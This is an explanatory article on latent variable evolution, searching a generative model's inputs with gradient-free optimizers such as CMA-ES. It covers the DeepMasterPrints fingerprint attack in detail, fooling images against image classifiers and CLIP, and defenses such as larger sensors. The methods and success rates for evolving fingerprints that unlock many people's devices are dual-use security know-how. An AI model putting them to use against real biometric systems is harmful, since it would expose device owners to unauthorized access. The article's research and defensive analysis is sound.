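# Latent variable evolution: gradient-free search in the latent space of generative models

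## What is latent variable evolution, and why search a generator's inputs?

Latent variable evolution (LVE) is a method of searching for an object, such as an image, a molecule or a game level, that scores well on a given test. It uses a generator and a scorer. The generator is a trained neural network that turns a short list of numbers into one kind of object, such as a face or a fingerprint. The scorer rates that object, and can be a fingerprint matcher, an image classifier, a game-playing program or a person. An evolutionary algorithm, or any other algorithm that needs only scores, adjusts the numbers until the generator produces an object that scores well.

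The name comes from *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), by Bontrager, Roy and colleagues at New York University and Michigan State University, who evolved synthetic fingerprints that each match many people. A companion paper, *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018), by Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, replaced the scorer with a person. Researchers had already combined evolution with neural networks for decades, but mostly to find a network's weights. In LVE, the weights stay fixed after training, and evolution changes only the inputs.

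### Scores, exploits and missing gradients

A scorer is a proxy for a quality that is hard to measure directly. For example, an image classifier's confidence in the label "starfish" is a proxy for whether the picture shows a starfish. The search maximizes a fitness function, which researchers build from the scorer's output and any terms they choose to add. Every scorer makes mistakes, so some objects, called exploits, score highly without having the quality. The score doesn't distinguish exploits from real successes, so the search returns whichever it reaches first. A designer who gets an exploit has wasted the run, but a security researcher may be looking for one, since a fake fingerprint that a matcher accepts exposes a weakness in the matcher.

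Most optimization that involves neural networks follows a gradient, which gives how fast the score would rise or fall with a small change to each input number. The algorithm then changes the inputs in the direction that raises the score. This requires access to the scorer's internals and a score that varies smoothly. The fingerprint project had neither. A commercial matcher returns which people an image matches and how well, but not which pixels mattered. The fitness was the number of people matched, and almost any small change to the image leaves that number the same, so the slope is zero until a change brings one more person's match above the threshold. An evolutionary algorithm can still use this count because it only has to compare candidates with one another.

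Searching without gradients is a concession to circumstances, and when a gradient is available there is usually good reason to use it. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture. They looked for a single image that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings at once. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. Gradient descent on the pixels, using CLIP's weights, produced an image that scored about 0.54 on every title after 1,000 steps. LVE, using only the scores, reached about 0.33 on most titles after 18,000 iterations. The comparison is not quite clean, because the gradient method could also set every pixel freely.

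### Generators, latent codes and the data manifold

Early work on LVE mostly used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, real or generated, and outputs an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. Training alternates between them. One update raises $D$'s output on real images and lowers it on generated ones; the next changes $G$ so that its images get a higher output from $D$. Both updates act on a single quantity, which $D$ maximizes and $G$ minimizes:

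$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first average runs over training images and the second over random vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that for networks of unlimited capacity, the only solution is a generator whose images follow the distribution of the training data exactly, and $D$ then outputs 1/2 for every image. Real networks fall short of this. A generator can map many different inputs to nearly the same output, and Bontrager and colleagues expected their GAN to cover only part of the range of real fingerprints.

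The variational autoencoder (VAE), from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), has no adversary. An encoder takes a training image $x$ and outputs a small Gaussian cloud of possible vectors $z$, described by a mean and a variance for each number. Training draws one vector from the cloud and passes it to a decoder, which has to rebuild the image. The objective has two terms:

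$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it penalizes clouds that stray from a fixed standard Gaussian $p(z)$. Without that penalty, the encoder could scatter the training images so far apart that the points between them don't decode to anything sensible. The penalty pulls the clouds together around zero, so a random draw from the standard Gaussian has a fair chance of decoding to a sensible image. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator.

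In both designs the vector $z$ is the latent code. It is called "latent" because people can tell what its numbers mean only by looking at the object the generator produces. The latent prior is the distribution from which codes are drawn in training and in ordinary use. It is usually a standard Gaussian, so each number is drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 99.7% of draws fall between −3 and 3. To get a new face from a trained generator, a user normally draws a code at random and accepts the result. The code can be short. The fingerprint generators take 100 numbers, and those of *Deep Interactive Evolution* take 20.

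The manifold hypothesis would explain how so few numbers can stand for a picture with thousands of pixels. According to this hypothesis, which Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues survey in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), real data of a given kind lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A computer that repeatedly set every pixel at random would, for practical purposes, never produce a natural image. Yet slightly deforming a natural image gives another natural image, so natural images form continuous sheets inside a space that consists almost entirely of static.

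Measurements broadly support the idea that images vary along far fewer dimensions than the count of numbers that encode them. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that the photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, vary along only 26 to 43 dimensions, although each is encoded by 150,528 numbers. Such estimates are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) covers a test on 698 pictures of one sculpted face in which only the camera's position and the lighting vary, so the true number of dimensions is thought to be three. Eight estimators gave values from 3.49 to 25.71. Even the highest is far below the 4,096 pixels in each picture, and LVE relies only on the number of dimensions being much smaller than the number of pixels.

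The data manifold may also come in separate pieces, which matters more for a search. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that images of different classes, such as different handwritten digits, lie on disconnected manifolds. A generator that maps one connected Gaussian cloud continuously onto images cannot reproduce the gaps. Some ordinary codes must therefore produce objects between classes, and these may be unlike anything the scorer has evaluated before.

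### The search loop

A direct search for the best object would maximize $S(x)$ over every possible object $x$, where $S$ is the fitness function. LVE maximizes $S(G(z))$ over latent codes $z$. Once the generator is ready, the search runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of latent codes from a search distribution, which at the start usually resembles the latent prior.
2. Pass each code through the generator to obtain an object.
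3. Give each object to the scorer and compute its fitness.
4. Shift the search distribution toward the codes whose objects had the highest fitness.
5. Return to the first step with the new distribution, and stop when the fitness no longer rises or the computing budget runs out.

Bontrager and colleagues used CMA-ES, which samples from a Gaussian and reshapes it toward the best samples, and ran it for three days per fingerprint. For the fourth step, Fernandes, Correia and Machado instead tried a genetic algorithm in *Evolutionary Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*. It keeps a population of candidates, mixes numbers from pairs of good ones, and mutates the offspring by redrawing a few numbers from the latent prior.

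The change of variable makes the search space much smaller. One of the two fingerprint generators was trained on grayscale crops of 128 by 128 pixels, each of which is 16,384 numbers with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has about 39,457 digits, and hardly any of those images resemble a fingerprint. The generator's 100 inputs can reach a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside that space, and training has placed the surface close to the data manifold. This restriction, called the generative prior, makes some objects easy to reach and others hard or impossible. It excludes good solutions as well as bad ones, because the search can never find a kind of fingerprint that the GAN failed to learn.

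How tightly the search is restricted depends on the generator. Freiberger and colleagues used the VAE decoder from Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image system, so they searched 7,056 latent numbers instead of the 338,688 in a color image of 336 by 336 pixels. That is 48 times fewer, compared with 164 times fewer for the fingerprints. The search found an image that CLIP scored as a match for all ten paintings, but people saw nothing recognizable in it, or nothing related to the titles.

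### What a search over raw images finds

An experiment from before LVE had a name gives a reason to use a generator. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images against two classifiers of the time. LeNet reads handwritten digits from MNIST with a 0.94% error rate. AlexNet sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and its first guess is wrong 42.6% of the time. An image's fitness for a class was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that class. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, kept the best image so far for each class. In each round, it mutated one of these at random and checked whether the result beat the current best image for any class.

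The experiment compared two ways to encode an image. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. It starts from random noise. The indirect encoding evolves a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color. One change to a CPPN alters many pixels together, so its images tend to be symmetric and repetitive.

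Both encodings fooled LeNet almost at once. By generation 200 its median confidence was 99.99% on images that did not look like digits. The direct encoding worked less well on AlexNet, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes it found images resembling television static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, with images that a person would not recognize without a hint. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports a similar median, 86.7%, for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Many of the CPPN images contained a feature of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or orange against blue for a starfish.

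Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures, and the CPPN encoding could produce them. On the website Picbreeder, where people choose which images survive, users had bred CPPN pictures that both humans and AlexNet could name. Evolution didn't explain the failure either, because gradient ascent on the pixels also gave mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99% confidence. Both searches lacked any pressure toward images that look like real photographs. Comparing the two encodings also separates two benefits of LVE that are easily confused. A more compact description of images made the search far more efficient, but it did not keep the search away from exploits. The description has to come from real data to do that.

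Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier, which learns $p(y|X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$, divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per class. The region for "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish, and deep inside the region, far from any border, confidence is high whether or not the image shows a starfish. A model that also represented $p(X)$, the probability of the image itself, could discount confident labels on improbable images. They noted that generative models at the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

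Repairing the scorer worked only in part. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as a new class and retrained. With LeNet, they repeated this until they had trained 15 networks, but evolution still found unrecognizable images that the last network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. With AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images, which people had bred to be recognizable, into the new class. It had learned to recognize CPPN images in general, which would help little against images from other sources. Averaging the confidence of three different networks did not prevent fooling either. After 4,000 generations, evolution had produced images for 231 classes at 90% confidence or more.

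AlexNet and LeNet are long obsolete, but the CLIP result of 2023 shows that the weakness outlived them. The idea of bringing in a model of the data has also survived, and LVE uses it in a different form from the one proposed in 2014. A GAN gives no explicit value for $p(X)$, so it can't be used to penalize an improbable image after the scorer has rated it. It can instead generate the candidates, so that the search never proposes most of the improbable images. Bontrager and colleagues call a trained GAN a compact and robust mapping from code to image, where robust means that most codes give a valid image of the intended kind. The fingerprint paper also argues that a search confined to fingerprint-like images is more likely to find something that works on people and matchers outside the experiment.

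### Two ways the promise can fail

The generator makes convincing objects from codes like those it received in training, but the basic loop doesn't restrict the search to such codes. In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, a mutation adds Gaussian noise to a code, with a standard deviation of up to 1, and repeated additions spread the codes more widely than the latent prior does. Bontrager and colleagues think this mismatch likely caused the visual flaws that built up the longer people bred an image. In the fingerprint search, the average latent number in some cases lay more than three standard deviations outside the training distribution, and the resulting prints were visibly distorted. The search space was still only 100 numbers wide, but the generator had not been trained to produce convincing output across much of it.

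The other failure can occur with ordinary codes, because a scorer can be wrong about objects that the generator normally makes. Before evolving anything, Bontrager and colleagues found that fingerprints from random codes matched the wrong person twice as often, on average, as real fingerprints did. Keeping the search close to the latent prior does not remove these errors, because the ordinary samples already include exploits, and the search only has to pick the ones that score highest.

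## How did evolved latent codes produce fingerprints that match many people?

A phone's small fingerprint sensor reads only part of a fingertip, so two readings of the same finger may barely overlap. *MasterPrint*, by Roy, Memon and Ross (2017), explains that phones therefore store several partial prints when the owner enrolls a finger, and unlock if a later reading matches any one of them. This also gives a stranger's finger several chances to match by accident.

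A matcher scores the similarity of two prints, and the phone accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but makes the phone reject its owner more often. The master-print studies mostly test FMRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Bontrager and colleagues treat 0.1% as realistic because they doubt that many systems run at 1% and think 0.01% would inconvenience users.

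The FMR applies to a single comparison, but a login involves many. Suppose a phone stores 12 partial prints and a stranger's print has an independent 0.1% chance of matching each of them. The chance that at least one matches is $1 - 0.999^{12}$, or about 1.2%. If the owner enrolls a second finger in the same way, there are 24 comparisons and the chance rises to about 2.4%, even though the matcher still meets its specified FMR of 0.1%.

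Those figures are for an average print, and some prints match strangers far more often. Roy, Memon and Ross called a partial print a MasterPrint if it matched more than 4% of the other people in a dataset. In NYU Tandon's announcement of the work, *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, Memon compares this to guessing that a phone's PIN is 1234, which he says is right about 4% of the time. An attacker with a MasterPrint can try it on any phone without knowing anything about the owner, much as attackers try common passwords on many accounts. Security researchers call both dictionary attacks.

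### The first MasterPrints were lists of points

Many matchers reduce fingerprint images to templates and then compare the templates. A template lists the position and angle of each minutia, a point where a ridge ends or splits. The MasterPrints of 2017 were templates of this kind.

*Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates* (Roy, Memon and colleagues, 2018) summarizes two ways that Roy, Memon and Ross obtained MasterPrints, fingerprints that match many people. The simpler was to compare every print in a dataset with all the others and keep the ones with the most false matches. The other was to start from one of these prints and improve it by hill climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. To stop minutiae from crowding together, the hill climber could place them only on a grid of 9-by-9-pixel cells, and it could choose from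 only 16 angles.

Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes the main results. At an FMR of 0.1%, an attacker with five tries and five different MasterPrints could match 26.46% of the people in a dataset with 12 stored prints per finger. The figure was 65.20% in a second dataset, which had about 80 partial prints per finger that the researchers had cropped from full ones. The datasets came from different kinds of sensor, so the number of stored prints may not explain the whole gap, but the 2017 paper found that it made a large difference. MasterPrints were also much easier to find among partial prints than full ones.

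The 2018 study replaced hill climbing with three population-based searches, one of them CMA-ES. A template could have up to 30 minutiae, and each took four numbers: two for position, one for angle, and one that switched the point on or off. The search therefore adjusted 120 numbers. It began from the 75 best MasterPrints in the training data and maximized the share of people matched:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - \phi(M, F^i_t)\bigr)\right)$$

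Here $M$ is the candidate, $N$ is the number of people, and $F^i_t$ is the $t$-th of person $i$'s $T$ stored prints. The function $\phi$ equals 1 if the matcher accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't. If the matcher accepts any of a person's prints, a factor in the product is 0, so the product is 0 and that person adds 1 to the sum. Further matches with the same person add nothing, so the search is rewarded only for matching more people.

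The new searches did much better than hill climbing. On the dataset with 12 prints per finger, at the strictest FMR of 0.01%, one hill-climbed template matched about 2% of people, while one from particle swarm optimization, the best method there, matched about 5%. Particle swarm optimization moves a group of candidates toward the best positions they have found so far. With five tries, hill climbing matched 4.72% of people, CMA-ES matched 10.83% and particle swarm matched 17.50%. At an FMR of 0.1%, five templates could match 47% of people.

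The evolved templates also suggest why some prints match so many people. The search tended to remove minutiae at the edges, which are mostly extraction errors, and add them near the core, the center of the ridge pattern. Nearly every partial print in that dataset includes the core, so minutiae placed there could line up with those in almost anyone's print.

To fool a real sensor with a template, a person would first need to turn it into an image from which to make a fake finger. Software can rebuild an image from minutiae, but the process loses information and may reduce the number of matches. This approach also works only against matchers that rely on minutiae, and Bontrager and colleagues gave the iPhone as an example of a system that doesn't. They wanted to search for the image directly, which required a generator.

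### How Bontrager and colleagues evolved an image

Bontrager and colleagues trained two generators on different kinds of fingerprint. The first was trained on NIST Special Database 9, a public collection of inked prints from 5,400 people, with each finger rolled across paper. They used only the right thumbs, shrank each print to 256 by 256 pixels, and cut a random 128 by 128 square from it each time it was used in training. The second was trained on FingerPass DB7, which has 12 prints per finger and was used in the earlier MasterPrint studies. It contains partial thumbprints from 720 people, taken with a capacitive sensor, which detects electrically where the ridges touch it. Each print is 144 by 144 pixels, about the size an iPhone of the time recorded.

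Both generators were Wasserstein GANs, which are easier to train than ordinary GANs. In an ordinary GAN, a discriminator that becomes much better than the generator stops giving it a useful gradient, so the two networks have to improve at a similar pace. A Wasserstein GAN trains on an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn the distribution of generated images into the distribution of real ones. This distance shrinks as the generated images improve, however good the discriminator is. Bontrager and colleagues could therefore train the discriminator thoroughly, which also makes the generator less likely to collapse onto a few outputs.

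The capacitive generator produced better images than the rolled one, with cleaner and better-connected ridges. The rolled generator left smudges, probably because it was trained only on random crops, which made the overall shape of a print hard to learn. Its images stopped improving after 120,000 updates and then turned blocky. To check that software would also treat the images as fingerprints, Bontrager and colleagues extracted minutiae from them. The generated images had about as many minutiae as real prints, while images of random noise had none.

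Bontrager and colleagues divided the 720 people of the capacitive dataset into two halves of 360. They used CMA-ES to search the generator's 100 latent numbers for an image that matched as many people as possible in one half, according to VeriFinger 9.0, a widely used commercial matcher. They chose CMA-ES because it learns which numbers should change together, and they expected the inputs of a neural network to depend on one another. They ran the search for each generator at each of the three FMR settings, which gave six fingerprints, and then counted matches among the 360 people in the other half. They used the same capacitive data for the rolled generator, so its prints had to match people whose prints came from a different type of sensor.

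An early draft also describes a gradient-based method for someone who can't run the target matcher. It trains a neural network to recognize more than 5,000 people, with one output for each, then uses gradients passed back through that network and the generator to find a latent code that activates as many outputs as possible. A later version presents only the evolutionary search.

According to the description of the setup, the search scored candidates on the "test set" half of the data, in which case the test results would mean little. This is probably a wording mistake, because five of the six prints matched more people in the training half than in the test half, and a search on the test half should have produced the opposite pattern.

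### How many people the prints matched

The bottom two rows of the table show the hill-climbed MasterPrints of 2017, which Bontrager and colleagues used for comparison. The top row is the chance that at least one of 12 independent comparisons gives a false match.

| | FMR 0.01% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, 12 comparisons | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11.4% |
| Capacitive print, training half | 6.94% | 29.44% | 89.44% |
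| Capacitive print, test half | 1.11% | 22.50% | 76.67% |
| Rolled print, training half | 5.00% | 13.89% | 67.50% |
| Rolled print, test half | 0.28% | 8.61% | 78.06% |
| One earlier MasterPrint | 1.88% | 6.60% | 33.40% |
| Five earlier MasterPrints, tried in turn | 6.88% | 30.69% | 77.92% |

The best-known result is the 22.50% in the middle column. At a realistic security setting, one synthetic image matched 81 of 360 people whose fingerprints were not used in the search. That is more than three times the share matched by a single earlier MasterPrint, but less than the share matched by five of them. At the 1% setting, the single evolved image matched about as many people as the five earlier MasterPrints together.

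At the strictest setting, the evolved image matched a smaller share of people than the single earlier MasterPrint, 1.11% against 1.88%. The counts are very small, since 1.11% is four people and 1.88% of 360 would be about seven, so a repeat of the search could easily reverse the order. The drop from the training half, where the same image had matched 25 people, is harder to dismiss. Most of what the search learned at this setting was evidently specific to the people it trained on. The particle swarm templates of 2018 had also reached about 5% at this FMR on the same dataset, although Roy and colleagues used an older version of VeriFinger, 6.1.

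The fitness function probably makes the search harder. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, almost every random image matches nobody, so CMA-ES has few differences in fitness to guide it. Roy and colleagues started their searches from real prints that already matched unusually many people.

Only the rolled print at 1% did better on the test half than on the training half, by more than ten percentage points. That is odd for an image evolved on the training half, and it suggests that the two halves may differ in how easy their prints are to match. Each row for an evolved print gives the result for one image per setting rather than an average over repeated searches, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

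### How much of this is chance

At an FMR of 0.1%, the capacitive image matches 22.5% of the people in the dataset. The FMR is the share of individual comparisons that falsely match, and each person has 12 stored prints, so an average print would match 1.2% of people. The capacitive image therefore matches about 19 times as many people as an average print at an FMR of 0.1%, about 9 times as many at 0.01%, and about 7 times as many at 1%. Dividing 22.5% by 0.1% would give 225, which overstates the advantage more than tenfold, but the result is still a serious weakness for a security system.

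The 1.2% figure treats the 12 comparisons as independent, but all 12 prints come from the same thumb and share many ridges. According to Boing Boing's excerpt from the 2017 study, one MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the individual prints in this dataset and 10.6% of the people. If the comparisons had been independent, a 1.4% match rate per print would have given $1 - 0.986^{12}$, or about 15.6% of people. The actual share is lower because when one print of a thumb matches, others from that thumb are more likely to match too, and those extra matches add no new people.

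Chance alone would match at most 1.2% of people, because 12 comparisons at 0.1% each produce an average of 0.012 matches per person, and the share of people with at least one match can't exceed that average. If the 12 prints always matched or failed together, the share would be 0.1%. The true figure is between the two, so the evolved print matches at least 19 times as many people as chance would.

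The estimate that an ordinary print matches 1.2% of people could also be too low. It assumes that VeriFinger wrongly accepts only one in a thousand of these comparisons, as its setting specifies. But a small print contains less information than a full one, and *PrintListener* (2024), a later study of master prints, finds partial prints much more prone to false matches. The best baseline would be a direct count of how many people the average real print in the dataset matches.

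Some of the advantage came from the generator, whose unevolved prints already had double the FMR of real ones on average. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces common fingerprint features more often than they occur in real data. With 12 independent comparisons at 0.2% each, a random generated print would match about 2.4% of people. The evolved image matched over nine times as many, so most of its success at this setting came from the search.

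### Testing the prints on other matchers

A print that matches many people on VeriFinger might exploit errors that only VeriFinger makes. To check this, Bontrager and colleagues tested their images on matchers not used in the search. One was Bozorth3, an open-source program from the US standards institute NIST, and the published version of the paper adds a commercial matcher from Innovatrics.

An earlier draft has the fullest Bozorth3 results. The rolled prints matched 0.14%, 16.25% and 55.83% of people at FMRs of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. At the 0.1% FMR, this is almost twice the rolled print's score on VeriFinger and nearly 14 times chance. The capacitive prints, which had done better than the rolled prints on VeriFinger, matched 0.00%, 5.28% and 6.67%. Their result at the 1% FMR is below the 11.4% expected from independent chance matches, so there is no evidence at that setting that their success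 on VeriFinger carried over to Bozorth3.

The six percentages can't all be results on the test half, although the draft labels them that way. One person out of 360 is 0.28%, so 0.14% is impossible. All six correspond to whole numbers of people only if Bozorth3 compared the prints with all 720 people. This probably makes little difference to the results, since the search never used Bozorth3, but the people counted would include some whose fingerprints the search used to evolve the prints.

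Bontrager and colleagues offer reasons for the gap between the rolled and capacitive sets. NIST developed and tested Bozorth3 on rolled prints, so it may perform poorly on images that look like capacitive ones. The capacitive prints also had a lot of noise in the middle, which can fool one matcher but usually not a second. The rolled prints were more coherent, and Bontrager and colleagues took their success as a sign that they contain features common to many real fingers. But VeriFinger and Bozorth3 both use minutiae, so success against both doesn't show that the images would fool a matcher that uses something else.

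In the published version, the capacitive print's result on Bozorth3 is lower still, at 2.78% of people for an FMR of 0.1%. The paper calls this around 30 times the expected rate, apparently by dividing 2.78% by 0.1%, the rate for a single comparison. The chance rate for 12 comparisons is 1.2%, so the print matches only about 2.3 times as many people as expected by chance. If the generator's doubled FMR also held on Bozorth3, a random, unevolved print would match 2.4%, so three days of evolution may have added almost nothing on this matcher.

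It isn't clear which print produced the 2.78%. According to the published table's caption, the transferred prints were evolved at an FMR of 1%, but according to the text, they were evolved at 0.01%. On VeriFinger, at the settings for which they were evolved, the 1% capacitive print matched 276 of the 360 test subjects and the 0.01% print matched four. Weak transfer from the 1% print would mean that even a very successful exploit of VeriFinger barely affects Bozorth3, but the 0.01% print hardly worked on new people even on VeriFinger.

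### Tests since 2018

*Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (Charity, Memon and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a replication, and its team includes two of the original authors. They used the same capacitive dataset, again divided in half, but replaced VeriFinger 9.0 with VeriFinger 12.0. They tried to train a new Wasserstein GAN, found the results unsatisfactory, and switched to a VAE. They then evolved single prints with CMA-ES for up to 10,000 generations and averaged the results over ten trials.

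On average, an evolved print matched 0.95% of test subjects at an FMR of 0.01%, 17.92% at 0.1%, and 72.72% at 1%. The rate at 0.1% is about 15 times what independent chance would produce. These figures are a little below those from 2018, but Charity and colleagues caution that the change of software version rules out a direct comparison, and they suggest that their limit on generations may have reduced the number of matches. Still, a different type of generator and a newer matcher produced nearly the same pattern, averaged over evolved prints, so the original result is unlikely to have come from one lucky search.

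The study mainly examined sets of prints that each cover different people, but it also included a control, which counted the people matched by at least one of ten random prints generated by the VAE without evolution. At 0.1%, the ten random prints matched 6.75% of the test subjects, while a single evolved print matched more than twice as many. At 1%, the ten random prints matched 53.77%, and evolution added less. A system that allowed ten tries at this loose setting would fail about half the time against generated prints that nobody had optimized.

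The control also casts some doubt on how general the doubled FMR is. Comparing ten prints with 12 stored ones makes 120 comparisons per person. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one match would be about 11.3%. The observed rate was 6.75%, which gives no sign that the VAE's prints match strangers unusually often. It doesn't prove that they are ordinary, because correlation between comparisons could explain the shortfall. The doubling may have been a feature of the 2018 GANs. Charity and colleagues misread the earlier paper when they write that it found no matches for unevolved prints. The images in which the matchers found no minutiae were random noise.

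Bontrager and colleagues tested their prints only in software and left tests on real devices to future work. Charity and colleagues also worked only in software. Other researchers have since deceived real scanners with silicone casts of computer-generated prints, but each cast imitated one person's stored template. A print made to match many people would also have to be turned into a physical object, and losing a little detail in the process could eliminate many of its matches.

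*PrintListener*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, shows that master prints remained a concern. It uses the sound of a finger rubbing on a surface to help infer the person's fingerprint pattern, then tries master prints suited to that pattern. At an FMR of 0.1%, the attack succeeded within five attempts against 52% of users with left loops, 48.8% with right loops and 53.7% with whorls. These rates are more than double the 22.5% from 2018, but that figure was for one attempt with no information about the target. The success rate was also markedly higher against partial prints than against complete ones, so the weakness of small sensors still matters.

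Manufacturers can respond by making the sensor larger. Godfrey Cheng, then vice president of marketing at the fingerprint sensor maker Synaptics, told Biometric Update for *researchers develop neural network training method to generate effective fingerprint fakes* that his company had foreseen this kind of attack when it chose to invest in larger sensors. Cheng had a product to sell, but the research also supports using larger sensors. He added that Synaptics' software looks for signs that the object on the sensor isn't a real finger. This is a separate defense that could stop a fake finger whatever pattern it carries.

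A phone can also choose more carefully which prints to store. In *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) proposed a way to do this at enrollment. The software scores each candidate print on how well it matches the owner's other prints and on how little it resembles any of the 30 MasterPrints in a reference collection. It averages the two scores and selects a small set of high-scoring prints that together cover the finger. Storing fewer prints reduces a stranger's chances of a match, and leaving out the most vulnerable ones reduces them further. They report that this can be effective against MasterPrints without making the phone worse at recognizing its owner. They tested it with MasterPrints that came from people outside the reference collection but were made with the same 2017 methods, so it is uncertain how well the selection would work against evolved images.

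## Which gradient-free optimizer works best in a latent space?

Published comparisons mostly favor CMA-ES, which Bontrager and colleagues used for their fingerprints, and its close variants. These algorithms have beaten genetic algorithms and differential evolution in searches for faces and for images that excite neurons. Covariance matrix adaptation may contribute little to this advantage, because the matrix hardly changed during a run in the largest latent space that researchers have studied closely.

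### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian cloud. The cloud has a center $m$, an overall width $\sigma$, called the step size, and a covariance matrix $C$, which sets its shape. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the cloud is round. Otherwise it is longer in some directions than in others. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the sampling step as

$$x_k = m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

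where $\lambda$ is the population size and, in LVE, each $x_k$ is a latent code. The algorithm scores the objects that the codes produce, ranks them, and then updates $m$, $\sigma$ and $C$.

Suppose a fingerprint generator takes only two latent numbers, and the fitness is the number of people matched. The search starts with $m = (0, 0)$, $\sigma = 1$ and a circular sampling distribution. The default population in two dimensions is six candidates.

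| Latent code | People matched | Weight in the new center |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8) | 9 | 0.637 |
| (0.6, 1.0) | 7 | 0.285 |
| (1.0, −0.4) | 5 | 0.078 |
| (−0.3, 0.5) | 4 | 0 |
| (−0.9, −0.2) | 2 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −1.3) | 1 | 0 |

The new center, (1.01, 0.76), is a weighted average of the best three codes. The weights depend only on rank, so the center would have moved to the same place if the best code had matched 300 people instead of nine.

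To set the step size $\sigma$, CMA-ES keeps a running total, called an evolution path, of the center's recent moves. When several moves point the same way, the path grows longer than random moves would make it. The search could have covered that distance in fewer, larger steps, so $\sigma$ goes up. When the moves cancel one another out, $\sigma$ goes down. In the example, after only one move, the scaled path has length 1.50, compared with the 1.25 expected from random ranking, so the default settings raise $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.06.

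The last update stretches the cloud along directions that have just worked:

$$C_{\text{new}} = (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p\,p^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, y_i\, y_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $y_i$ is the step from the old center to the $i$-th best code, divided by $\sigma$, $w_i$ is that code's weight, and $p$ is a second evolution path. The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ are about 0.155 and 0.058 in two dimensions, so the matrix keeps 79% of its old value. The result is

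$$C_{\text{new}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.13 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new cloud is about 29% longer along the line of the center's move than across it. (The current default also gives negative weights to the worst codes, which narrows the cloud along their directions. This calculation leaves them out.)

### When many candidates tie

A ranking is informative only if the scores differ, and scoring prints by the number of people they match often gives many candidates the same score. With 100 latent numbers, the default population is 17, and the best eight codes determine the new center. If three of the 17 prints match one person each and the others match nobody, the three successful codes take the top ranks and receive 69% of the weight. The other 31% goes to five codes picked arbitrarily from the 14 that failed.

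If none of the 17 candidates matches anyone, the center moves entirely at random, and the step size has no tendency to rise or fall. This continues until a candidate matches someone. It is likely to happen early in a fingerprint search at the strictest security setting.

Hansen suggests sampling more widely when candidates tie, but he regards a flat fitness function mainly as a reason to stop the search and reformulate the function. For a fingerprint matcher, one option is to break ties by the average similarity score, which changes even when the number of matches doesn't.

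### What more dimensions cost

The default population is $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$ for $n$ latent dimensions, which gives 17 for 100 dimensions and 22 for 512. The covariance matrix grows much faster, with $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries, which is 5,050 for 100 dimensions and 131,328 for 512.

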